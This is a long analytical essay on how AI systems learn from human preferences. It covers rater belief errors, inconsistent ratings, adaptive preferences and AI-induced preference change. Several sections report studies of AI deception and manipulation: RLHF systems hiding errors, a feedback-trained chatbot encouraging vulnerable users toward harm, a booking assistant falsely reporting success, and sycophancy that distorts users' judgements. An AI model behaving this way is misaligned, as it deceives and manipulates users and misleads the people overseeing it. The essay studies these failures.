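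Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 to the user, a failed installation with a visible error −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error −6, because the fault is harder to find. A rater who sees no error thinks it 80% likely that the computer is untouched and 20% likely that a failure has been hidden, so she values what she sees at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one is σ(−1.2 − (−5)) = σ(3.8), or about 0.98. The reward model learns that hiding the error is 3.8 better, when it is actually 1 worse. The rater would prefer the visible error only if she were more than 83% sure that seeing no error meant a failure had been hidden.

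Collecting more ratings makes the reward model more accurate about how things look to the rater, which is not what the user cares about. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system optimised this way by RLHF either is as good as the best possible system or has at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, where the system makes the rater overestimate its results, for example by hiding an error. The second is overjustification, where the system gives up something valuable to make a good impression, for example by producing needlessly long logs. Neither fault requires the system to intend to deceive anyone.

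Lang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this happens in practice. In two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, language models learned deceptive behaviour from raters who saw only part of the models' work or had little time to check it. OpenAI also reported that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important.

If designers knew what a rater believes when she sees a clean screen, they could correct for it, as the careful observer did for Anna's trust in labels. Small experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest that this can improve results. But knowing her beliefs may not be enough. In the installation example, designers can infer from the rater's comparisons that a clean screen is worth −1.2 to her on average. That average is consistent with the true values, but also with an untouched computer being worth −1.5 and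 a hidden failure being worth 0. An AI that learned the second set of values would prefer hiding a failure to leaving the computer alone. Designers could also inform raters before asking them, by showing them more of what happened.

### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Correcting for false beliefs works only if the person has an underlying preference to recover. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked people the same political question months apart, many gave answers that looked random. Paul Slovic and other psychologists later found that people often build a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they may choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked to rate each option separately.

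Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in the data used to train AI. They studied PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies during conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. They reasoned that someone with a real preference should give similar answers when asked again later, when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, when the options are reordered, and when a related question tests the same value.

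They tested the first kind of consistency on PRISM by finding 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. They then sorted the cases into four categories:

| Kind of answer | Example from PRISM | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
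| Constructed preference: the person forms a view while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task failed or the person misread it | A reply that merely repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: a real view, though not yet settled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

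The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so finding 25 non-attitudes among them (57%) doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. The categories also depend partly on the subject matter. Ghafouri and colleagues classify inconsistent scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they see no basis for having a preference about one. Their finding that inconsistent scores for generic content were always non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition. A person who scores replies by comparing them with others she has recently seen could have a reason to give the same greeting different scores.

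It is also unclear how common inconsistency is. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of similar PRISM prompts rated by the same person had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix check that used the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool, 55% of almost 44,000 pairs had such gaps.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers used three pairs of requests in PluriHarms that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Both requests in one pair asked how to dangerously increase a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems, yet one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average ratings for that pair were 80 and 65, so the wording affected more than a few careless raters. Still, three pairs are very few, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

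### Would removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when designers combine such answers. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of her ratings. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because it means that her ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general.

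People with below-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios. The researchers simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each request counted as harmful. They report that removing the less consistent people reversed the decision for 18.6% of requests. In an appendix, they count 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

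The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, although the abstract describes that figure as a shift caused by removing inconsistent raters. If the halves are the same size and rated the same number of requests, removing one moves the average by only 6.6 points.

A more serious problem is that nobody in this test answers the same question twice. Suppose Ben gives 90 to every request that mentions cruelty to animals. Carla gives 20 to a question about how to recognise cruelty and 95 to a request for instructions on how to commit it. If their other ratings vary about equally, Carla gets the higher ratio and counts as less consistent, even if she thought harder about each request and would give the same ratings next month. So the 13.2 points could partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge case by case. To show that unstable raters are more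 lenient, researchers would have to ask people the same questions again.

The results suggest that the choice of raters affects what a system learns to treat as harmful. But as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is not yet known whether removing inconsistent raters would improve the system. Demographic and psychological traits didn't predict who would be inconsistent, so designers could not simply recruit a more reliable kind of person.

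### Do unstable answers reveal weak preferences?

Someone who sometimes chooses A and sometimes B may prefer A slightly. If she chooses A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score about 1.1 higher than B, which reasonably represents a weak preference. A rater who has no view and chooses at random picks each option half the time, so the model estimates a difference of zero, which is correct for someone who doesn't care. On this view, designers should keep the unstable answers, because the instability shows how strong the preferences are.

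Ghafouri and colleagues accept this defence for many constructed preferences, but it fails when an answer depends on something irrelevant. Suppose a rater with no view picks whichever reply appears first 75% of the time. If A always appears first, the data look exactly like a weak preference for A. Showing B first in half the comparisons brings A's share down to 50% and reveals that she had no preference. Errors that many raters share do more damage because adding raters doesn't cancel them out.

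Designers can easily vary the order, but every question needs some wording. If a person rates one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0, averaging gives 50, a rating she never gave. That average might reflect real doubt about how dangerous the request is, or she might have recognised the danger only when the request mentioned alarms, in which case 100 is closer to what she thinks. The average is the same either way, so someone would have to ask her which is true.

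Checking for non-attitudes need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answers. For a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend letting people answer "unsure", since survey researchers have found that offering "I don't know" changes the results dramatically. However, repeating questions does not reveal whether raters interpret them differently. Two raters can each answer consistently even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

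### Changes of mind and noise

People also change their answers because they have thought again, and then the new answer may deserve more weight than the old one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, time spent waiting, number of dependent children, past drinking and any history of violent crime.

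Participants could attend up to five sessions, with up to three days between them, and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

These 404 people gave their less frequent answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who chose all six answers by tossing a coin would do so about 34% of the time, so most participants were not answering at random. Their answers were less stable when more of a pair's features conflicted, when they took more features into account and, to a small extent, when they took longer to answer. This is roughly what one would expect if people found some decisions hard.

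The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much each feature mattered to that person. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). When the researchers trained models to predict individual people's choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can fully predict a person who answers the same question in different ways.

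Why these people's answers changed matters for an AI that is supposed to follow their values. Suppose someone chooses patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two. An AI that counts all her answers equally will favour A, while one that gives more weight to recent answers may favour B. The recent answers are the better guide if she has reconsidered, but the earlier ones are better if she has grown tired of the survey.

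A participant's choices alone do not show why she answered as she did. Some participants with fairly stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been saving effort, or may have worked out which features they cared about. Others kept using many features and changing their answers. Their views may not have formed yet, or they may have wanted to consider every patient afresh because so much was at stake. This is the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann described, since a changed answer can come from a change in what someone wants or in how well she acts on it.

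Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. If a participant says she stopped considering past drinking because she came to think it unfair to punish people for an illness, her later answers deserve more weight. But people who make up an answer can also make up a reason for it, so researchers would have to check whether she gives the same reason a week later and whether it fits her choices about other patients.

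## Should preferences shaped by hardship or propaganda count?

A person can give consistent, well-reasoned answers about what she wants and still want it only because of what she has had to go without, or because others taught her to want it. Her answers then report her preference accurately, but it is unclear how much weight that preference should have.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting what one wants to the options one has. The title chapter uses the example against utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it gives people what they want. On their view, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion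 can hardly justify keeping them from him. Also, if people's preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy preferences would no longer help anyone choose between policies.

Some changes of preference look like sour grapes but are harmless. A violinist who loses a finger may deliberately teach herself to love conducting. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. Someone who expects to hate opera, goes once and loves it has learned something about opera, and her preference doesn't depend on what else was available. She would go on loving opera if other theatres opened, whereas sour grapes tend to disappear quickly once people can have what they had rejected.

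It is harder to say exactly what separates the violinist from the fox. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposes that the fox is under covert influence, meaning that the true explanation of his preference would stop being the explanation if he knew it. The fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realised that he believed it only because they were out of reach. The violinist knows why she took up conducting and can carry on. Colburn points out that her awareness of what is happening to her can't be the whole difference, because people become hungry and sleepy without any conscious decision, and nobody thinks that this threatens their autonomy.

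### People who ask for little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the survey in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen drew attention to its results in the 1980s. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, it was 45.6% of widowers and no widows.

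Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, so Sen did not believe they were healthier. He thought they had come to regard poor health as normal. The figures alone cannot show this, because widows who felt ill but saw no point in telling a surveyor would have given the same answers. Either way, a government that relied on what people said would have concluded the widows needed almost nothing. Sen and Nussbaum argue that governments should look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

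Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks that Sen and Nussbaum group together several different conditions. Suppose a woman never asks for a place at the local school. On Breakey's account, at least five things could explain this:

- She wants to go, but others have convinced her that it would be wrong.
- She wants to go, but has learned that nothing she does makes any difference, or that her wishes don't matter.
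- She has stopped wanting to go, because wanting it only made her unhappy. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who recommended it.
- She has come to believe that schooling is no good to anyone, which is the fox's mistake.
- She runs schooling down whenever she thinks of it, but would admit to wanting it if a place came up.

A woman can still want to go to school even if she thinks it is wrong, has given up hope of going or merely disparages it. Breakey makes the same point about Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage whom Nussbaum describes. Vasanti did not prefer the abuse. She thought it was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. A utilitarian can therefore count her preference not to be abused and reject her belief that she must put up with it.

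This is a good defence of utilitarianism, but it doesn't help an AI that learns from behaviour, since the woman stays away from school in all five cases.

### Manipulation

Hardship can change what people want without anyone intending it, but manipulation requires someone to do the influencing. A manipulator influences a person by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning instead of giving her reasons to weigh.

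Colburn borrows an example of each kind from the philosopher Roger Crisp. In the first, a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film, and people in the audience leave their seats wanting some. The advertisement bypasses their reasoning altogether. In the second, a cosmetics firm links its Pongo Peach range with adventure, and a customer buys it believing that she just wants to look good. The firm exploits her desire for adventure, which has nothing to do with cosmetics. The link works only if it is left unstated, because a slogan telling adventurous people to buy this brand would be laughable.

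Hardship and propaganda can both shape preferences covertly, in Colburn's sense, but manipulation doesn't have to be covert. A regime may repeat a slogan until people who know it is propaganda come to believe it. The fox in the sour grapes fable is under covert influence even though nobody has manipulated him.

Adaptation, indoctrination and advertising also differ in what would undo them. In adaptation, the preference forms because an option is missing, so supplying the option may be enough to reverse it. Indoctrination gives people beliefs about what is right or possible while keeping objections away from them. A woman who believes that God forbids girls to study will not change her mind because a school opens, though she might if she met devout people who disagreed. Advertising that states a price or describes a product gives the buyer a reason, so it isn't manipulative. When advertising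 works by association, pointing out the association may end its effect. An AI that offered everyone more options would therefore correct some of these preferences and leave others unchanged.

### Three tests

Philosophers have proposed three ways to decide which preferences to discount, based on a preference's history, its content, or whether the person would endorse it on reflection.

Elster judges desires by their history. He sets aside those that came from a list of suspect processes, such as sour grapes, and treats the rest as autonomous. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which processes belong on the list. John Christman avoids this circularity by asking whether the person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it at the time. His test gives the right answer in the cinema example, since most people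 would object to the hidden frames.

But the test gives the wrong answer in Breakey's example of Amy, whose parents hoped to get rich from her talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and loves the game. Her preference fails the test because she would surely have resisted their methods if she could, yet stopping her from playing would do her real harm.

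A content test judges a preference by what it is for and ignores how it formed. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some objects of desire as more central than others to the quality of a human life. The test works well for a malnourished girl who has always eaten last and says she has enough, because we can see that she should have more food without investigating her childhood.

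A man born deaf, with a deaf wife and many deaf friends, may have no wish to hear. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes being able to use the senses, so a designer who discounted every preference that conflicted with the list would treat his contentment as a sign of deprivation. Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning assumes disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. Nussbaum herself asks governments to secure the capabilities and leave people free not to use them, but that freedom would help this man only if he were able to hear and chose not to.

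In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader proposes a narrower test. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined it under better conditions. The deaf man's preference is not suspect if he would keep it however well society accommodated him. Unfortunately, the test also clears preferences instilled by indoctrination so thorough that nothing could change them.

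The endorsement test lets the person decide whether her own preference counts. Breakey reports that Donald Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if its holder would endorse it after examining it. She must be able to keep the preference autonomously, however she acquired it. Amy passes this test easily, and the deaf man probably does too.

Colburn takes a difficult case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but also strongly wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. On reflection she would endorse her wish to obey and reject her reluctance, so a test based on reflective endorsement throws out the one preference that her upbringing failed to suppress. Asking her to reflect with better information might help, but that means working out what she would want in circumstances she has never been in.

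A rule that discounts a preference only if it fails at least two of the tests would sort these people sensibly. Amy's preference fails only on history and the deaf man's only on content, so both count. The obedient wife's wish to obey passes on endorsement but plausibly fails on history and content. The rule does not work, though, for a woman who lives where the law bars women from most jobs and who deliberately trains herself to stop wanting one. She knows why she did it and is glad she did, so her preference fails only on content. If the law changes, an AI that counts her preference in the ordinary way will have little reason to offer women like her any training.

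### Counting a preference for one purpose

Breakey argues that whether the preference should count depends on what it is being used for. He thinks the woman who gave up wanting a job may have acted wisely. People who drop a hopeless desire spare themselves disappointment and the effort of pursuing it, and nobody can control them by offering or withholding what they wanted. Her preference is therefore a good reason not to push her into a job. But it was wise because of the law she lived under, so it is no guide to whether her daughter should have the same preference, or how many training places there should be once the law has gone. Breakey concludes that adaptive preferences count when the question is what may happen to the person who holds them, but are a poor basis for distributing resources and opportunities.

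This also answers part of the charge of paternalism, which is the main objection to discounting preferences at all. Poor women already have husbands, officials and aid workers telling them what they really need, and an AI that ignored their answers would be doing the same. The discounting would also be very uneven. Advertising shapes what rich people want, but nobody proposes to ignore their preferences about cars. Outsiders also often mistake a sensible trade-off for a damaged preference. A mother who goes hungry so her children can eat may want food as much as anyone.

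Khader replies that a suspect preference should start a conversation. An aid worker who thinks a woman's acceptance of hunger is adaptive has a reason to ask her what she is protecting and what she would do if food were less scarce. The aid worker may be wrong, and suspicion alone does not entitle anyone to decide for the woman.

I find this persuasive for an aid worker with a few dozen clients, but someone still has to decide whose preferences are suspect, and people who depend on help have reason to say what the helper wants to hear. If an AI holds the conversation, it may also change the preferences it asks about.

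### What a system should do with people who ask for little

Suppose a clinic in Singur had served equal numbers of widowers and widows and used a system that divided 100 appointments in proportion to reported ill health. With widowers and widows reporting ill health at a ratio of 48.5 to 2.5, the widowers would have received 95 appointments and the widows 5. More data would not have helped, because it would only have made the system more certain that widows rarely say they are ill.

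The example is hypothetical, but any system that measures need by requests will supply little to people who ask for little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn in general terms that the sum of people's elicited preferences may not track their welfare.

Part of the problem is easy to correct. A woman who buys the cheapest rice because she can't afford better still prefers better rice, and a system that knows her budget can infer this. But a widow who regards constant pain as normal would report good health even if the clinic were free and next door. Designers have three options for cases like hers.

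They could discount what she says and assume, for example, that widows are as ill as widowers. This would move 45 appointments to the widows at once. But it depends entirely on the assumption being right, and it treats a widow who is well as someone who doesn't know her own condition. If the system then booked her in against her wishes, it would also override a refusal that Breakey thinks should stand.

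They could ask again with more options available. The system might offer the widow a free home visit from a female doctor, then ask about her health after the visit. Her second answer would rest on experience, and it would probably change if she had been belittling something she secretly wanted. It might not change if she believed that her health didn't matter. A changed answer wouldn't always be better, since she might only be trying to please the doctor.

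The designers could instead widen the options and leave the choice to each widow, by reserving 50 appointments for widows and making them easy to use. This fits Nussbaum's emphasis on capabilities. But if widows used only 5 in the first month, a system designed only to satisfy current preferences would give the other 45 to the widowers who were asking for them. The designers would have to protect the reserved places with a rule that didn't depend on demand, and they would need some view of what people need to decide what to reserve. Sick widowers would also wait longer while the places stood empty.

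Reserving places and asking again after a visit work better together than alone, because low use in the first month could mean that the widows are well, have given up, or haven't been told they may come. The system would still treat each widow's refusal as final for her own treatment, but not as evidence that other widows need nothing.

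## What if the AI itself changes what people want?

In the cases of hardship and propaganda, people's preferences formed before any AI measured them. But people who use an AI every day may also pick up tastes and opinions from it. A system built to satisfy preferences can then succeed either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

### Why changing a taste can pay better than serving it

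Suppose a video service scores its recommender on how much Dana enjoys each evening's viewing. She loves documentaries, which give her 6 units of enjoyment an evening, and gets only 2 from clips of people shouting at each other. The service has few good documentaries but an endless supply of clips. After five evenings of clips she would acquire a taste for them, and from then on they would give her 9 an evening. Over T evenings (at least five),

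serving her taste earns 6T

changing her taste earns 2 × 5 + 9 × (T − 5) = 9T − 35.

Over one week, changing her taste scores 28, while leaving it unchanged scores 42. Changing it scores higher over any period of 12 evenings or more, and over 30 evenings the scores are 235 and 180. A system that tries different sequences of videos and keeps whichever scores highest can arrive at the clips without anyone at the service planning it.

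Whether Dana has gained depends on which of her tastes we judge by. By her original taste, a month of clips is worth 60 and a month of documentaries 180. If her new taste gives documentaries only 3 an evening, then by that taste the clips are worth 270 and the documentaries 90. The recommender's total of 235 matches neither value for the clips, because it rates the first five evenings by her original taste and the rest by her new one.

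### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this problem into a formal model. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a set of world states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything about her that affects how she evaluates what happens. An action can now change both the world and the person. The rule

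P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. If one way of behaving is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI should behave that way. Otherwise the designers have to say which θ judges each step.

In the paper's main example, an AI can at each step show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original state. The original Bob rates each showing at −100, and the believer rates it at +100. Suppose both rate doing nothing at 0.

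The model does not distinguish a changed preference from a changed belief, because θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Bob may have always wanted the truth and now just think he has found it. If so, good evidence might change him back, but no fact about the clips would restore Dana's old taste.

### Which self should judge?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Applied to the original Bob over three steps, they give these results:

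| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Those Bob has at that step | Converts him, for −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Converts him, for 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Initial | Those he had at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural | Those he would have had at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained | His current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone |
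| Short-sighted | His current ones, and the AI ignores all later steps | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Leaves him alone, if they choose his original preferences |
| Unanimous | All those he could come to have, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

Common training methods are uncomfortably close to the two objectives that convert him. A recommender that maximises clicks over time counts each click as it happens, so it scores each recommendation by the user's current preferences. In standard RLHF, a rater judges an answer after reading it, which resembles the final objective. An answer that flatters her or hides its faults has already influenced how she judges it.

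The other objectives don't lead the AI to change Bob's preferences in this case, but they fail in others. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when he starts using the AI, an AI that serves his initial preferences will keep supplying them and draw him back whenever he loses interest. Similarly, if a patient endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on his preferences would keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

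An AI that serves people's initial preferences can still change those people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate the life. The AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates each step of that life at −10.

An AI following the natural objective would let Bob recover if he would have done so anyway, but it would not help people develop better than they would alone, and it would still make Derek a poet. The constrained objective protects Derek by forbidding the AI to influence his preferences at all. The same rule would forbid a teacher to get a student interested in mathematics. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, it permits only inaction.

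A short-sighted system would leave Dana's preferences alone, since on her first evening documentaries score 6 and clips score 2. But some kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and loses her trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Such a system, however, again has a reason to change what Dana wants. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of models in which a person has two possible reward functions and can switch only once. If the average reward per step is higher after the switch than the best available without it, the switch is always optimal over a long enough planning period. For Dana, the reward per evening is 9 after the switch and 6 without it, and 12 evenings are long enough.

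A privileged set of preferences is only as good as the designers' choice of it. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of this kind.

Carroll and colleagues devised the unanimous objective themselves. It is the only one of the eight that guarantees that none of a person's possible selves would rather the AI had done nothing. But one dissenting self can veto almost anything, so the AI may often have to do nothing. The guarantee is also limited, because it only compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. If an evening without the service is worth 0 to Dana, then the old Dana, who values a month of clips at 60, and the new Dana, who values it at 270, both prefer the clips to nothing. The objective therefore allows the AI to change her taste, although the old Dana would have been three times better off with documentaries.

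They find that every objective either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They doubt that the best behaviour can be definitively defined when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Training on simulated people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried penalizing a recommender for changing users' preferences. They simulated users whose preferences were represented as angles, all starting near 130°. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those angles.

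An ordinary recommender trained by reinforcement learning shifted users' preferences far from where they had started. The researchers trained another to maximise the sum of three scores, which measured how well its recommendations suited users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The random recommendations stood in for having no recommender.

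| Choices judged by | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is 30%, which a company that depends on clicks would notice. The penalised recommender did well on the scores it was trained to raise, which shows that such a penalty can work, but not whether users would be better off. A real company would have to train its recommender on a model of its users learned from past clicks. When the researchers did that, the penalty still worked and reduced engagement by 14%.

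This study measured preferences directly because the simulation specified them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) measured what a language model learns to do to get approval. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

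In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% were gullible or dependent and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% and encourage them while treating everyone else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with and flatter users) and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

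Mixing in safety training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in others. For example, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The false booking confirmations changed what users believed. The therapy chatbot didn't need to change anything, because its users already had the harmful desire and it was rewarded for agreeing with them. Only a third setting came close to changing preferences. Undecided users asked whether to try something like smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. But the model may have changed only their beliefs about it.

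These results show that a small minority of users is enough to teach a model to manipulate people. They don't show how many real people would respond as the simulated users did, because simulated users react as their designers expect.

### What happens to real users

Real user feedback seems to match some of what Williams and colleagues assumed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding that potential.

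The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, which would be 76,000 a day for an assistant with 100 million daily conversations. Usually the assistant had agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, for example that colleagues were conspiring against her, rather than inventing something itself. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development.

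The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases. There are only four levels, though, so it could rate a conversation severe when a person would rate it moderate and still count as accurate. Because the problems are so rare, such errors could change the totals considerably.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for distortion that had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory the assistant had endorsed. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, such as users sending a message the assistant had written and then saying that the message wasn't really them. They detected no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method relies on signs such as regret, and someone whose values had changed completely would not regret the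 change.

An experiment can reveal changes that people don't notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models' replies contradicted that judgment 51% of the time.

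The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some got a version that took their side about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict, and the effects were larger.

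Thinking you were in the right is a belief, while willingness to apologise is closer to a preference. The change in willingness may follow from the change in belief, since few people want to apologise for something they think was justified. The flattering AI was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so some participants may have lacked a reason to apologise rather than stopped caring about that person. Participants answered the questions straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether either effect lasted.

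In the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, Lee (2026) reports that the version of this research published in *Science* in March 2026 had 2,405 participants. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) found a more reassuring result with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, some of them moral. The AI flattered people and offered more arguments for what they were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not expected. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect.

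The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a franker one, whereas Schwardmann compared people's choices with their own initial leanings. An AI can flatter people and still tell them enough to change their minds, and a franker AI would change their minds more. But the studies differ on what people like, since Schwardmann's participants did not prefer greater sycophancy. People may want something different from an adviser after a quarrel with a friend than when working through a set of decisions.

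Schwardmann measured choices, which can change if either beliefs or preferences do. The explanation offered is that the advice was informative, which suggests that choices changed mainly because beliefs did. To show that an assistant had changed what people want, researchers would have to correct any false beliefs it had given its users, ask those users again some weeks later, and compare their answers with those of people who had not used it.

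### What makes a change legitimate?

Even if designers could measure preference change perfectly, they would still not know which changes to prevent. Suppose the AI signs Bob up for a running club instead of showing him conspiracy theories. He hates the first session, at −100, and loves every later one, at +100. The mathematics is the same as before, but many people would now want the AI to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their model in general and conclude that its formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective.

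One approach is to look at how the change came about. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues describe some changes of mind as legitimate, such as those that come from deliberation. This works well for a decision about two patients, but Dana did not acquire her taste for clips by deliberating, and most people don't come to love opera that way either.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing the whole course of a person's preferences. The AI would aim at its best estimate of her well-being, subject to five constraints:

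- Inner coherence: it may not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would be under some baseline, such as having no AI.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI may not increase the factual errors that shape her preferences.
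- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards, so reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective. Epistemic integrity would protect him, provided the conspiracy theories are false. It would not help Dana, who has no false beliefs about the clips and is glad she discovered them. Unless the clips conflict with her deeper values, her protection depends mostly on bounded influence.

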